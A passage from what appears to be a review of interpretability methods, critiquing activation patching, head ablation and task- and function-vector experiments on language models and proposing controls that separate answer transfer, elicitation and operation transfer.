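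The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. To find necessary heads, Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. This method resembles the one in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which found small groups of heads whose removal hurt one ability but barely affected unrelated tests.

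On clock-time problems, zeroing Qwen's five highest-ranked heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of natural logarithm), leaving the answer with about 15% of its former probability. On every other kind of problem, the drop was at most 0.486 nats. Quirke then zeroed the leading head alone and restored its output in the second half of the prompt, which repaired 82% of the damage. With all five heads zeroed, restoring their outputs across the whole prompt repaired 72%. A classifier could also identify the kind of problem from the outputs of Qwen's selected heads with 77 to 91% accuracy. These results might suggest that the leading head is specific to time arithmetic.

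### Why a necessary head may not hold the operation

Suppose that in 7 + 2, the model uses a head only to carry the 7 to the last token. Zeroing the head makes the answer worse, and restoring it repairs the answer. If the head's output also contains information about the plus sign, a classifier can read "addition" from it, even if no later layer uses that information. The head then passes the tests for necessity, readability and repair. But copying its output into 7 − 2 doesn't change the answer, because that prompt already has a 7 in the same place.

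Some heads that a real model needs seem to deliver inputs, not an operation. *All for One* (2025) examined two layers of a Llama model that together have 64 heads, and found that arithmetic accuracy stayed at 95% after nearly 60 of them were removed. Of the heads that mattered, some attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, and the rest attended mostly to one of the two numbers.

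Quirke found that randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of problem at least as well as the selected heads did, so this information is readable from many heads. The classifier may also be relying on something broader than the operation. It identified the kind of problem with 91% accuracy from the combined outputs of the five heads selected for comparisons in Mistral. It identified which comparison the prompt asked for with only 4% accuracy from the leading head alone, though a single head also gives the classifier less input.

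*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that later layers may not use even precise information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) measured this for a classifier that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the classifier and the model used flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the classifier used flipped it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

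Repairing the damage by restoring a head's output at every token is weak evidence of the head's role, because this recreates the original run and would work whatever the head does. Partial restoration is more useful because it shows where the head's output matters. For Qwen's leading arithmetic head, restoring the output at the prompt tokens repaired 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the positions used to produce the answer repaired all of it. A head that matters only while the model is answering is a poor candidate for choosing the operation. Removing Qwen's head also spoiled about as many exact answers on other problems, mostly clock times, as on arithmetic.

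### Four controls for a transfer test

Take 7 + 2 as the source prompt and 7 − 2 as the target. A change in the answer from 5 to 9 could mean that the copied state carries addition or, as in the modulo example, only the result. Quirke's prompt pairs share their items, template and answer format, so they have this ambiguity too. The controls keep 7 − 2 as the target and replace the source:

| Control | Source | What a rise in 9 would suggest |
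|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 12 − 3 | The state carries 9 or general context, since the source contains no addition |
| Same computation | "Take 2 from 7" | The state carries general context, since the target already subtracts |
| Same prompt | 7 − 2 | The copying procedure itself changes the output |
| Matched random | Random numbers as large overall as the state from 7 + 2 | Any disturbance of that size has this effect |

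A transfer of addition has to outperform all of these, not just an unpatched run. The same-answer control can also use 7 + 2 as the source and 12 − 3 as the target. Moving the answer then leaves the target's answer at 9, while moving addition pushes the model towards 15.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) have already tested pairs of prompts with equal answers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, they copied states between sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, and between sums with different results. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, copying the output of the multilayer perceptrons around layer 20 had a large effect when the results differed and a much smaller one when they matched, so those layers held information about the result. The effect of the attention layers hardly depended on whether the results matched, which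 suggests that they carried the numbers to be added. The experiment shows that a patch from a late layer is likely to move an answer. It doesn't show where the model stores the operation, because both prompts asked for addition.

### Clock times in Qwen

A source prompt might ask for the time 3 hours after 5:00, and the target prompt for the time 3 hours before it. Copying the leading head's output from such a source prompt into the target raised the log-probability of the source answer (8:00 in this example) by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.3 times as likely. The rise was larger, 1.338 nats, when both prompts required the same computation.

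The same-computation source also asked for a subtraction, so copying from it could not have transferred addition. Even if the difference between the two figures is noise, the addition source had no extra effect that could be attributed to addition. Copying all five heads gave the same pattern, with 1.328 nats from the addition source and 1.600 from the control.

The same-computation patch lowered the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first from 62.5% to 50.0%. If the head had carried an instruction to subtract, the patch should have helped the target run or left it unchanged. Quirke also scored distractors, including impossible answers, and their scores rose along with the source answer's. The patch seems to have moved general context from the source prompt, which made many time-like outputs more likely.

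The head's position fits this reading. It is in the model's first layer, where its output can only be a weighted mixture of information about individual tokens. That output could include information about the word "after", but not a time that the model has yet to calculate.

### Why the top answer has to change

Quirke counts a transfer only if the patch changes which answer ranks first, and does so more than the controls. A real switch from subtraction to addition should change the model's answer. Changes in log-probability measure relative change, so an answer that goes from 0.1% to 0.34% gains about 1.2 nats without appearing in the output.

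| Model and problem | Heads copied | Damage repaired | Change in source answer (nats) | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Third-ranked | 100% | +0.001 | 0.9% |
| Llama, comparisons | Second-ranked | 95% | −0.210 | 0% |
| Llama, comparisons | Third-ranked | 104% | −0.015 | 0% |
| Mistral, dates | First-ranked | 102% | +0.001 | 0% |
| Mistral, comparisons | Top five | 83% | +0.088 | 9.9% |

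The repair figures come from restoring all or half of the prompt, and a figure above 100% means the score ended slightly above its original value. Copying most of these candidates had almost no effect, even though they are nearly ideal by the usual standards.

The Mistral comparisons show why a changed answer also needs a control. The patch reduced the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%, but patching from a source with the same answer reduced it from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the changed answers look like general damage.

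One part of a Qwen head's output came closer to a transfer. It carried information about ordered choices, such as largest and smallest, across numbers, letters, dates and times. As Quirke injected it more strongly, the gain in the source answer grew steadily from 0.067 to 0.222 nats. But none of the answers changed on ten prompts chosen because the competing answers were close, and same-answer controls could move the scores about as much.

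Dalton found a similar gap when copying states between the two Olmo checkpoints. The source and target additions differed in whether they carried a 1 into a certain column. The patch favored the predicted digit over the original in 42.2% of cases, but it never produced the complete predicted sum.

### What the failed transfers can rule out

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The tests cover all three models and all five types, but only selected attention heads, with 25 problems of each type. No head or group of heads passed. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the test could have detected a portable operation, and the positive controls resolve that question only for other kinds of state.

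The positive control in Qwen used a function vector, a representation of a task taken from the model's own states on worked examples. Adding it to a prompt that left the comparison unspecified raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. The failed head transfers were closer to this harder case, because the patch had to override an operation that the target prompt already specified.

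As a positive control, Quirke trained a two-layer model on addition and subtraction modulo 10, using three random seeds. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact state for the operation. Quirke could move this state to another prompt and override the operation there, which raised the rate of answers using the source prompt's operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random vector of matched size. Quirke treats the other two versions as inconclusive. They also show that a model can add and subtract perfectly without storing the operation where Quirke tested for it.

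Both successful interventions changed the hidden state, which all the heads in a layer contribute to. The failed ones replaced the outputs of one to five heads. As a positive control, the successes show that some interventions work, but not that replacing head outputs would have worked if a head did hold the operation. The null results therefore support the claim that these patches did not move the operation, but not the claim that no head holds it.

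A test's sensitivity can vary between models even when the kind of state stays the same. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing a direction from a model's states hurt its prediction of a particular token. The positive controls were directions that should affect that token by construction. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of them. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so a null result in that model would have been very weak evidence that a direction had no effect.

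Quirke's experiments on two-step problems such as (a + b) × c give a more precise null result. A direction in Qwen's hidden states clearly distinguished plus from minus inside the parentheses, but injecting it produced the source operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way (plus to minus and minus to plus). The true rate each way could still be as high as 10.9%, so the result rules out only a large effect for that direction at that layer. However, no positive control showed that an injection at that layer could change the operation, and for one of the two swaps the injection barely affected the model.

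Several heads might also hold an operation together, so that moving only one does nothing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether its effect would change if another component changed too. Two explanations can predict the same result for every single-component patch but different results for a joint patch. This may not matter in every circuit. For one pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

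Other researchers have moved rules successfully. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used three-word patterns in which the last word repeats either the first or the second. Copying certain heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none made Llama-3.1-8B follow the first-word rule in 39% of cases when the prompts shared words and 36% when they shared none. The 36% can't come from copying an answer. But the target prompt didn't specify a rule, so the patch didn't have to override one.

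In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) overrode a prompt's explicit request by copying attention queries from another prompt. They took the queries of 79 heads in Llama-70B from a prompt such as "find the fruit" and copied them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model chose the fruit in the new list in 86.3% of cases, compared with none when the queries came from 79 random heads. Copying the queries of a single head often had too weak an effect, possibly because the other heads counteracted the change.

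The same patch to the heads' queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list, although the model could still filter the list. In that order, the model seems to mark matching items as it reads them, so it relies less on applying the rule at the end.

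## Swaps in which every explanation predicts a different answer

A swap is hard to interpret when the source and target runs work on the same question, because almost anything that passes between them leads to the same answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used such pairs with grade-school math problems from GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. The model reasons step by step in the source run and is prompted to give only the final number in the target run. They copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last token of the target prompt, at the same layer, and let the model reply.

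### Patching reasoning into the same question

LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. On 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch made the target run give the right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 89.2%, 19.8% and 99.7%. LLaMA got 211 problems wrong even with reasoning, and at least one patch worked on all but six of them.

The 99.5% figure counts a problem as recovered if any of its patches worked. A LLaMA solution has about 170 tokens, and the researchers patched about half of the model's 32 layers, so a typical problem got more than 2,000 patches. Single patches worked much less often, 18 to 33% of the time in LLaMA and 24 to 35% in Qwen, depending on the layer. The best layer was the 17th in LLaMA and the last in Qwen. States from the first quarter of LLaMA's reasoning worked 33.6% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22.0%.

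Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the states mattered by replacing the state in each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length. The target run still gave the right answer in 20.7% of cases. They conclude that a general disturbance explains about a fifth of the effect and the states' content explains the rest.

This control is weaker than it looks because it includes only patches that had already succeeded. The random vectors were therefore compared with a success rate of 100%, although real states succeed in only 18 to 33% of all patches. Even if content didn't matter and every patch had the same chance of working, random replacements for the successful ones would have failed most of the time. A fair comparison would use random vectors for all patches, including those that failed. The random vectors would then probably succeed less than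 20.7% of the time, since the selected patches come mostly from easier problems. Other results do suggest that content matters. In LLaMA, states from verbs worked in 41.8% of cases and states from the numbers in a calculation in only 13.2%.

The researchers also used 64 problems to test which token of the target prompt to patch, and found the largest effect at the last token. But they measured how much the patch lowered the probability of the number the target run would have given without the patch, and a patch can do that without making the right answer more likely.

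Neither control addresses the larger ambiguity, which is that several explanations predict the same answer. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 7, and she sells the rest for $2 each. If the copied state contains the final answer, the target run outputs 18. If it contains the 9 eggs left over, the target run can double that and output 18. If the state only makes the model reason in steps, the model can still solve the problem from the prompt and output 18.

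The replies fit the last explanation best. LLaMA was right in 62.5% of cases when it wrote out a full solution after the patch, but in only 10.8% when it gave just a number, which is barely more than with no patch. Patching at the best single combination of layer and position in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered up to 80% of the problems if the model had enough room to write. The source run had written little of its calculation by then, so these states probably held few finished answers. Most of the effect therefore looks like elicitation, though a state from the same problem could also carry a plan or a useful number.

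### Directions sorted by the right answer

The follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), extended the method to 25 tasks. It patched every reasoning token's state at a late layer and sorted the states by whether they produced the right answer. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's did.

For each question, they averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

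| Mean accuracy over 25 tasks (%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Rotated to the average of its failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Rotated to a direction averaged over the task | 46 | 50 |

The rotated runs beat step-by-step reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 87% when the researchers inserted the direction at anything from half to four times its normal length, so the direction's length was not the reason. A linear classifier could tell successful states from failed ones within tasks. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so the two groups differed in more than where they came in the reasoning.

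But sorting the states requires the correct answer, so the experimenters may have supplied that answer themselves. On Boolean Expressions, where every answer is True or False, the question's own direction gave 100% accuracy in both models, and LLaMA wrote only about three tokens per question. If the right answer is True, the successful states are those that make the model say True. Subtracting part of the failed states' average then gives a direction that favors True, even if none of the states contains reasoning. The average of the failed states scored 7% in LLaMA and 13% in Qwen, as one would expect if it favored the wrong word.

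The control with task averages supports this reading. Averaging over many questions mixes directions towards different answers, and on most tasks the gain disappeared. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a regressor to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, and this brought no gain either. The average direction did help on two arithmetic tasks, raising LLaMA's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on long arithmetic expressions. An average over hundreds of questions can't contain the answer to each of them, so here it must have elicited something general, probably the tendency to write out steps.

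### Giving each explanation its own answer

Neither study patched a single state from one question into a run on another. Doing so would separate the explanations if the experimenter chose the numbers carefully. Suppose that in the target problem, Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5, leaving 3 × 4 − 5 = 7. In the source problem, she has 5 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 2, leaving 5 × 6 − 2 = 28. The experimenter copies a state from the source run into the target run.

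| What the target run takes from the copied state | Calculation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 4 − 5 | 7 |
| The final answer, 28 | None | 28 |
| The total number of pens, 30 | 30 − 5 | 25 |
| The number of boxes, 5 | 5 × 4 − 5 | 15 |
| The number of pens per box, 6 | 3 × 6 − 5 | 13 |
| The number given away, 2 | 3 × 4 − 2 | 10 |

A reply of 28 suggests that the target run relayed a finished output. A reply of 25 suggests that it took an intermediate value from the source and combined it with its own inputs. The experimenter can also detect elicitation by choosing a target problem that the model gets wrong without the patch. If the model replies 7 with the patch, the state has helped it solve its own problem.

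The design fails if the two problems share a number that makes two explanations predict the same answer. For example, if Ana also gives away 5 pens in the source problem, the source's answer is 30 − 5 = 25, which is also the reply expected if only the total passes. Unlike in a same-answer control, the two problems here must have different answers, as they do in the modulo example.

### Relaying an answer or looking it up

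He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a test on this principle and checked it on networks whose workings they knew. They studied small language models made of modules that exchange messages. The design comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes that use it. In the main models, one module can read only who holds each object, and another can read only where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires information from both.

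In their example, Jeff holds the football in the target run and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the source run, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu replace the first module's message in the target run with its message from the source run. If the second module ignores the new message, the model answers "room". If the message contains the source run's answer and the second module relays it, the model answers "kitchen". If the message names Bill and the second module looks up his location in its own records, the model answers "hospital". He and Wu choose the pairs from the facts alone, before looking at any output, and keep only those with three different answers.

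To calibrate the test, they built two kinds of reference network. In one, the part that writes the answer receives only the sender's message, so the sender has to work out the answer. In the other, the sender passes on a person's name and the receiver looks up the place. Both kinds answered every held-out question and depended on their messages. After the swap, the first kind always gave the source's answer, and the second kind always gave the combined answer. The test was right in all 4,096 cases.

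The four main models answered 98% of held-out questions that needed both modules. After the swap, they gave the combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the source's answer in 1.0%, and the target's original answer in 0.7%. Without the swap, they gave the combined answer in 0.4% of cases.

If the source run makes a mistake, a relay would repeat that mistake in the target run, and comparing the replies only with the source's correct answer could miss it. He and Wu therefore also compared the replies with the source run's actual output. In 1,994 cases, that output differed from both the combined answer and the target run's usual output. After the swap, the target run gave the source's output in 12 of these cases and the combined answer in 1,969.

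They also trained four models on less data, and these answered only 64 to 75% of the questions correctly. The swap produced the combined answer in 61 to 73% of cases. In 90 to 96% of cases, the reply matched what the same model said when it was given the combined facts directly, mistakes included. Most of the failures therefore came from the models' limited ability, not from the swap.

The best demonstration uses two models that work in opposite ways but differ only in their training data. In training the first, He and Wu scrambled the answering module's records so that only the sender could work out the answers. Accuracy and message removal didn't distinguish the models, since both got at least 511 of 512 questions right and both failed without messages. Neither did a conventional swap, in which the source's answer and the combined answer are the same, because both models gave that answer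 every time. When the two answers differed, the first model gave the source's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the second gave the combined answer in all 512.

He and Wu then tested how the message acts in the main models. They kept the swapped message but restored the queries the answering module had originally used to search its records. This brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Keeping the original message and inserting only the changed queries reproduced the effect of the swap just as often. The message therefore works by changing which record the module looks up.

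These models have only 6.9 million parameters, and their modules have no other way to communicate. He and Wu also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which first writes a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect is clear but much weaker than in the purpose-built models. In both settings, one part passed a value, such as a name, that the receiving part could already look up.

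### How deep the patch goes

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) applied a similar design to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary language model with 64 layers. Each prompt has a table that pairs four languages with letters, followed by a short passage in one of those languages. The model has to give the letter for the passage's language. In one prompt, the table pairs Finnish with W, Japanese with K, Swedish with V and Turkish with Z, and the passage is in Japanese, so the answer is K.

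Each prompt assigns letters to languages at random. Suppose the source passage is in Turkish, which the source's table pairs with B and the target's table pairs with Z. If the copied states carry the language, the target run should look it up in its own table and answer Z. If they carry the finished answer, the run should favor B. Mazaheri patched the last tokens of the prompt and had the model choose among the four letters in the target's table. His score was the rate of the combined answer (Z in this example) minus the average rate of the two irrelevant letters. A patch that only scrambles the computation should raise all the wrong letters about equally and score close to zero.

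| Layer patched | Combined answer above the irrelevant letters (points) | Target's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 33 | About 0 | 91 to 93 |
| 36 | 7 to 11 | 81 |
| 39 | 30 to 40 | 55 |
| 42 | 32 to 38 | 53 |
| 45 | 23 to 34 | 45 |
| 48 to 57 | 14 to 32 | 17 to 21 |

The ranges in the middle column come from three random pairings of sources with targets. The choice of pairing can change the results a lot. Mazaheri tried four pairings in a related task about tracking objects, and between 15 and 23 of 42 model components had a significant effect, depending on the pairing. Only 14 had a significant effect in all four.

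The copied states may have carried the source's language even though a patch at layer 33 or earlier had no effect on the answer. The passage in the target prompt was still Japanese, so later layers could read it again and replace the patched value. To see whether the value lasted, Mazaheri measured how strongly the source's language was readable several layers after the patch. It had vanished after a patch at layer 33, about half remained after one at layer 36, and it lasted after patches from layer 39 on. He favors the rereading explanation but notes that other forms of interference would produce the same result. Hiding the passage after the patch would help distinguish between these explanations.

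A very late patch, by contrast, can replace the last part of the computation, so that the model gives the source's output without a lookup in the target's table. Mazaheri thinks this happens in the deepest layers and treats a collapse in the target's accuracy as the warning sign. The randomized tables allow a more direct check, because the combined answer sometimes matched the source's own answer by chance, as it did in eight pairs in a set of 60. His rates at layer 57 imply that the model gave the matching letter in seven of those eight pairs but gave the combined answer in only 15 of the other 52. That is 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so at this depth the patch was probably relaying the source's output.

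At layer 48, the same calculation gives a different result. The model gave the combined answer in four of the eight pairs and in 25 of the other 52 (48%). Copying the source's output can't easily explain this, because the source's letter was usually different. Low accuracy is also an ambiguous warning sign, because even a successful swap removes the target's original answer, as it did in 99.3% of cases in He and Wu's main models.

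This matters for gemma-4-31B, the other model in which Mazaheri found a clear effect. At layer 37 of 62, the combined answer was 11 to 17 points above the irrelevant letters, and the target kept its own answer in about three quarters of cases. At layer 40, the gap was 55 to 65 points, and the target kept its own answer in only 9 to 15% of cases. Mazaheri interprets the jump as copying of the source's late computation. But if the tables overlap as little as they did in Qwen, copied letters would rarely match the combined answer, so layer 40 could equally be where the swap works best. Counting how often the model's unrestricted reply is the source's own letter would settle which explanation is right.

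At layer 39 of Qwen, Mazaheri also compared copying the full hidden state with copying only the part that attention adds at that layer. Both kinds of copying made the source's language almost equally readable. But on the same 80 pairs, copying the full state changed the answer to the combined one in 29 cases, while copying only the attention output did so in one.

### Changing one input at a time

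The tests so far start with a guess about which value a state carries. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how to check several candidates by using sources that differ from the target in a single input. They trained small 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The input D says which digit, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

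⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this is ⌊255/16⌋ = 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. Three separately trained models got an average of 99.83% right on combinations of N and B that they had not seen.

The formula suggests that the model computes Bᴰ, then the quotient N / Bᴰ, then the remainder. The hidden states seemed consistent with this. At the token for D, a linear readout recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient. This could mean that the model computes the quotient at this token and passes it to the positions where it writes the answer.

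To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the D token with those from a source run, and left the rest of the target run unchanged. Each source run differed from the target in only one of N, B and D, and had a different answer. The table shows the example above, where the target answer is 15.

| Change in the source | Reply if the finished answer passes | Reply if the quotient passes | Reply if only D passes | What the models did |
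|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 200 | 12 | 12 | 15 | Kept the target's answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 10 | 5 | 9 | 15 | Kept the target's answer in 100% of cases |
| D = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gave the source's answer in 99.84% of cases |

Changing D alone would not have shown what passed, because all three explanations predict the source's answer. The other two changes rule out the finished answer and the quotient. Changing B also rules out Bᴰ, since a value of 10 instead of 16 would have led to a reply of 9. Only D itself fits all the results. The quotient was readable at the D token, but the answer positions did not use it from there.

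The quotient was most readable at layer 2, but blocking the answer positions from reading the D token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Replacing what they read at layer 1 alone produced the source's answer in 67.6% of cases on average, with a range from 42.7% to 81.1% across the three models. Layer 1 reads states that have passed through only one layer, so the answer positions were getting most of the information they needed very early. Much of the quotient was also readable in the same networks before training, when they could not yet have learned to compute it for the task.

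Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention connections that would be enough to get most answers right. About a fifth of the connections gave 93.4% accuracy, and N, B and D mostly reached the answer positions by separate routes. The experiments do not show how those positions turn the three inputs into a digit, so the models may still compute the quotient there.

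## Vectors made before the test question is seen

Researchers can also keep the answer out of a message by making the message before they choose the question. In the modulo example, a state copied from a run on x = 4 may contain the number 3. But a vector computed only from the inputs 0 to 4, then used unchanged at x = 7, can't contain the work for x = 7, because no model had been given that input. Any setting used with the vector, such as its strength, also has to be fixed before the question is chosen. If the researchers choose the strength by trying values on the test questions, they let in information about the answers.

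Making the vector before the test question is seen excludes answer transfer, unless the vector is large enough to list answers to every likely question. The vector may still raise the score in other ways. It may favor certain outputs whatever the question. This would hardly help with the rule 3x + 2, since the eleven inputs have eleven different answers and a vector that always favors 3 would be right only once. But if the question is only whether the result is odd or even, always favoring "even" would be right for six of the eleven inputs. A receiver that had scored 0 because it replied with numbers would then score 6 without having received the rule. A fixed vector may also trigger an ability that the receiver already has.

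### From worked examples to a vector

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", it will probably write "light". Its weights haven't changed, so something in its hidden states must mark the task as finding opposites. Two groups independently looked for this in 2023, and one of them, Hendel, Geva and Globerson, called what they found a *task vector*. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which takes the hidden state at the last arrow and inserts it at the arrow of a new prompt containing only "big →". The model then answers as if it had seen the examples. The inserted state may also contain "light", but that would be the wrong answer for "big".

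In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the other group, Todd, Li and colleagues, built the vector from a few attention heads instead of the whole state. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples of a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled example outputs, so that "hot" might be paired with "night". They inserted one head's average at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They selected the heads with the largest gains across all tasks, ten in GPT-J, and used the same heads for every task. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. They added it to the last token's hidden state in new prompts, about a third of the way up the model.

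On prompts with no examples, the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 67.7% of cases with the antonym vector and 0.3% without it.

These scores cover only items that the model answers correctly with ten examples in its prompt. This is a sensible way to measure how much of the examples' effect the vector captures, but it means that the model could already produce every right answer, so the experiment could show only elicitation.

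### Testing for a bias towards output words

Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding step to the vectors themselves. The top words for the country-to-capital vector were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the top words for the plural vector were plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets". These results suggest that the vector might simply make every capital more likely, and that the model, having just read "Netherlands", might pick Amsterdam through its own associations.

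To test this, they built substitute vectors that give the same readout as the originals for the top 100 words but can differ in every other way. If only the list of words matters, the substitutes should work as well as the originals.

| Accuracy of GPT-J without examples (%) | Original vector | Substitute matching 100 words | Substitute matching all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
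| Capitalizing a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital of a country | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

For antonyms, capitalization and French, the 100-word substitutes were nearly useless, so those vectors contain more than a short list of likely outputs. For capitals, the list alone may account for most of the effect. The last column is harder to interpret, because 50,000 scores computed from a vector of only a few thousand numbers nearly determine the vector. A substitute that matches all of those scores can be close to a copy of the original, so its success is weak evidence that a word list alone is enough.

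Two other results count against the idea that the vector simply biases the model towards certain words. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, although such a bias should still work there. Todd and colleagues also made vectors for new tasks by arithmetic, such as adding the vectors for "capital of the first country in the list" and "copy the last item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task in its prompt. No example of the combined task had gone into the vector. The same arithmetic mostly failed for other tasks, with 7% for the antonym of the last word and 6% for its French translation.

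### What a fixed vector carries

A vector made from examples also picks up their format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted antonym vectors from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. They added each vector to Llama-3.1-70B while it processed a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translation and ended in "salty". The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The French vector raised the probability of tokens that begin French antonyms. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, and none of the five tokens it raised most was an antonym. The model had not seen this query during extraction, so the bracket shows that an output bias can carry over to a new question.

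Opiełka and colleagues avoided much of this by instead choosing heads whose outputs stayed similar for the same task across all three formats. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, though they generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched.

Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector works like a single worked example, blended from those in the prompt. One example often isn't enough to determine a rule, as in the modulo example. If they are right, the vectors should fail on two-way mappings, where each member of a pair must produce the other, and they found this failure in real models.

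A constant vector also can't adjust to the question. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared one with a linear map that computes a different vector from each question's own hidden state. The constant vector reached 55.72% accuracy and the map 75.21%. The map still meets the rule that the message be fixed before the test question is seen, because the researchers fitted it on other questions. The map passes on information from the examples, and the receiver supplies the question.

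The mismatched-message control, which gives each question the message made for another question, changes nothing when all questions share one vector. The nearest equivalent is to use a vector for a different task, which Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They started from prompts with shuffled examples and measured how much each vector made the model favor the right answer over another answer of the same type, so a general preference for, say, past-tense verbs would not count. As a reference, they replaced the last token's states at all remaining layers with those from a prompt with correct examples.

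| Share of the reference effect | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for this task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Vector for this task, at natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The effect was specific to the task in Llama, but in Qwen a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well, so the gain there can't be attributed to information about past tenses. Perhaps any large, structured vector would have reduced the influence of the misleading examples. "Natural length" in the last row means the length of the difference between the states from correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times this length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so they weren't simply recreating the state that correct examples produce.

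Shih and colleagues also found that a model can compute with an inserted value. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed one part of the current state inside the model, but not in the written text. The model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the output changed to match. The edit therefore supplied an input that the model's own rule could use, rather than a finished output.

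### A reasoning direction moved between models

The vectors discussed so far were each used in the model they came from. Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose 12-point gain on MATH was an earlier example of elicitation, transfer a vector from one model to another in three steps.

First, they run the sender on a set of questions under two conditions, one in which it shows the capability and one in which it doesn't. For step-by-step reasoning, one prompt asks the model to think in steps and the other asks only for the answer. At each layer, they average the difference between the last token's hidden states:

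v = (1/n) Σ [h_steps(qᵢ) − h_direct(qᵢ)].

In some runs they instead use the direction in which these differences vary most. Neither version needs the correct answers.

Second, they translate v for the receiver. They run both models on the same questions and keep only the k directions that best summarize each model's states. They then fit a linear map from the sender's k coordinates to the receiver's. Third, they add the translated vector to the receiver's last-token state at every layer and rescale the result to the state's original length. They prompt the receiver to give only the answer.

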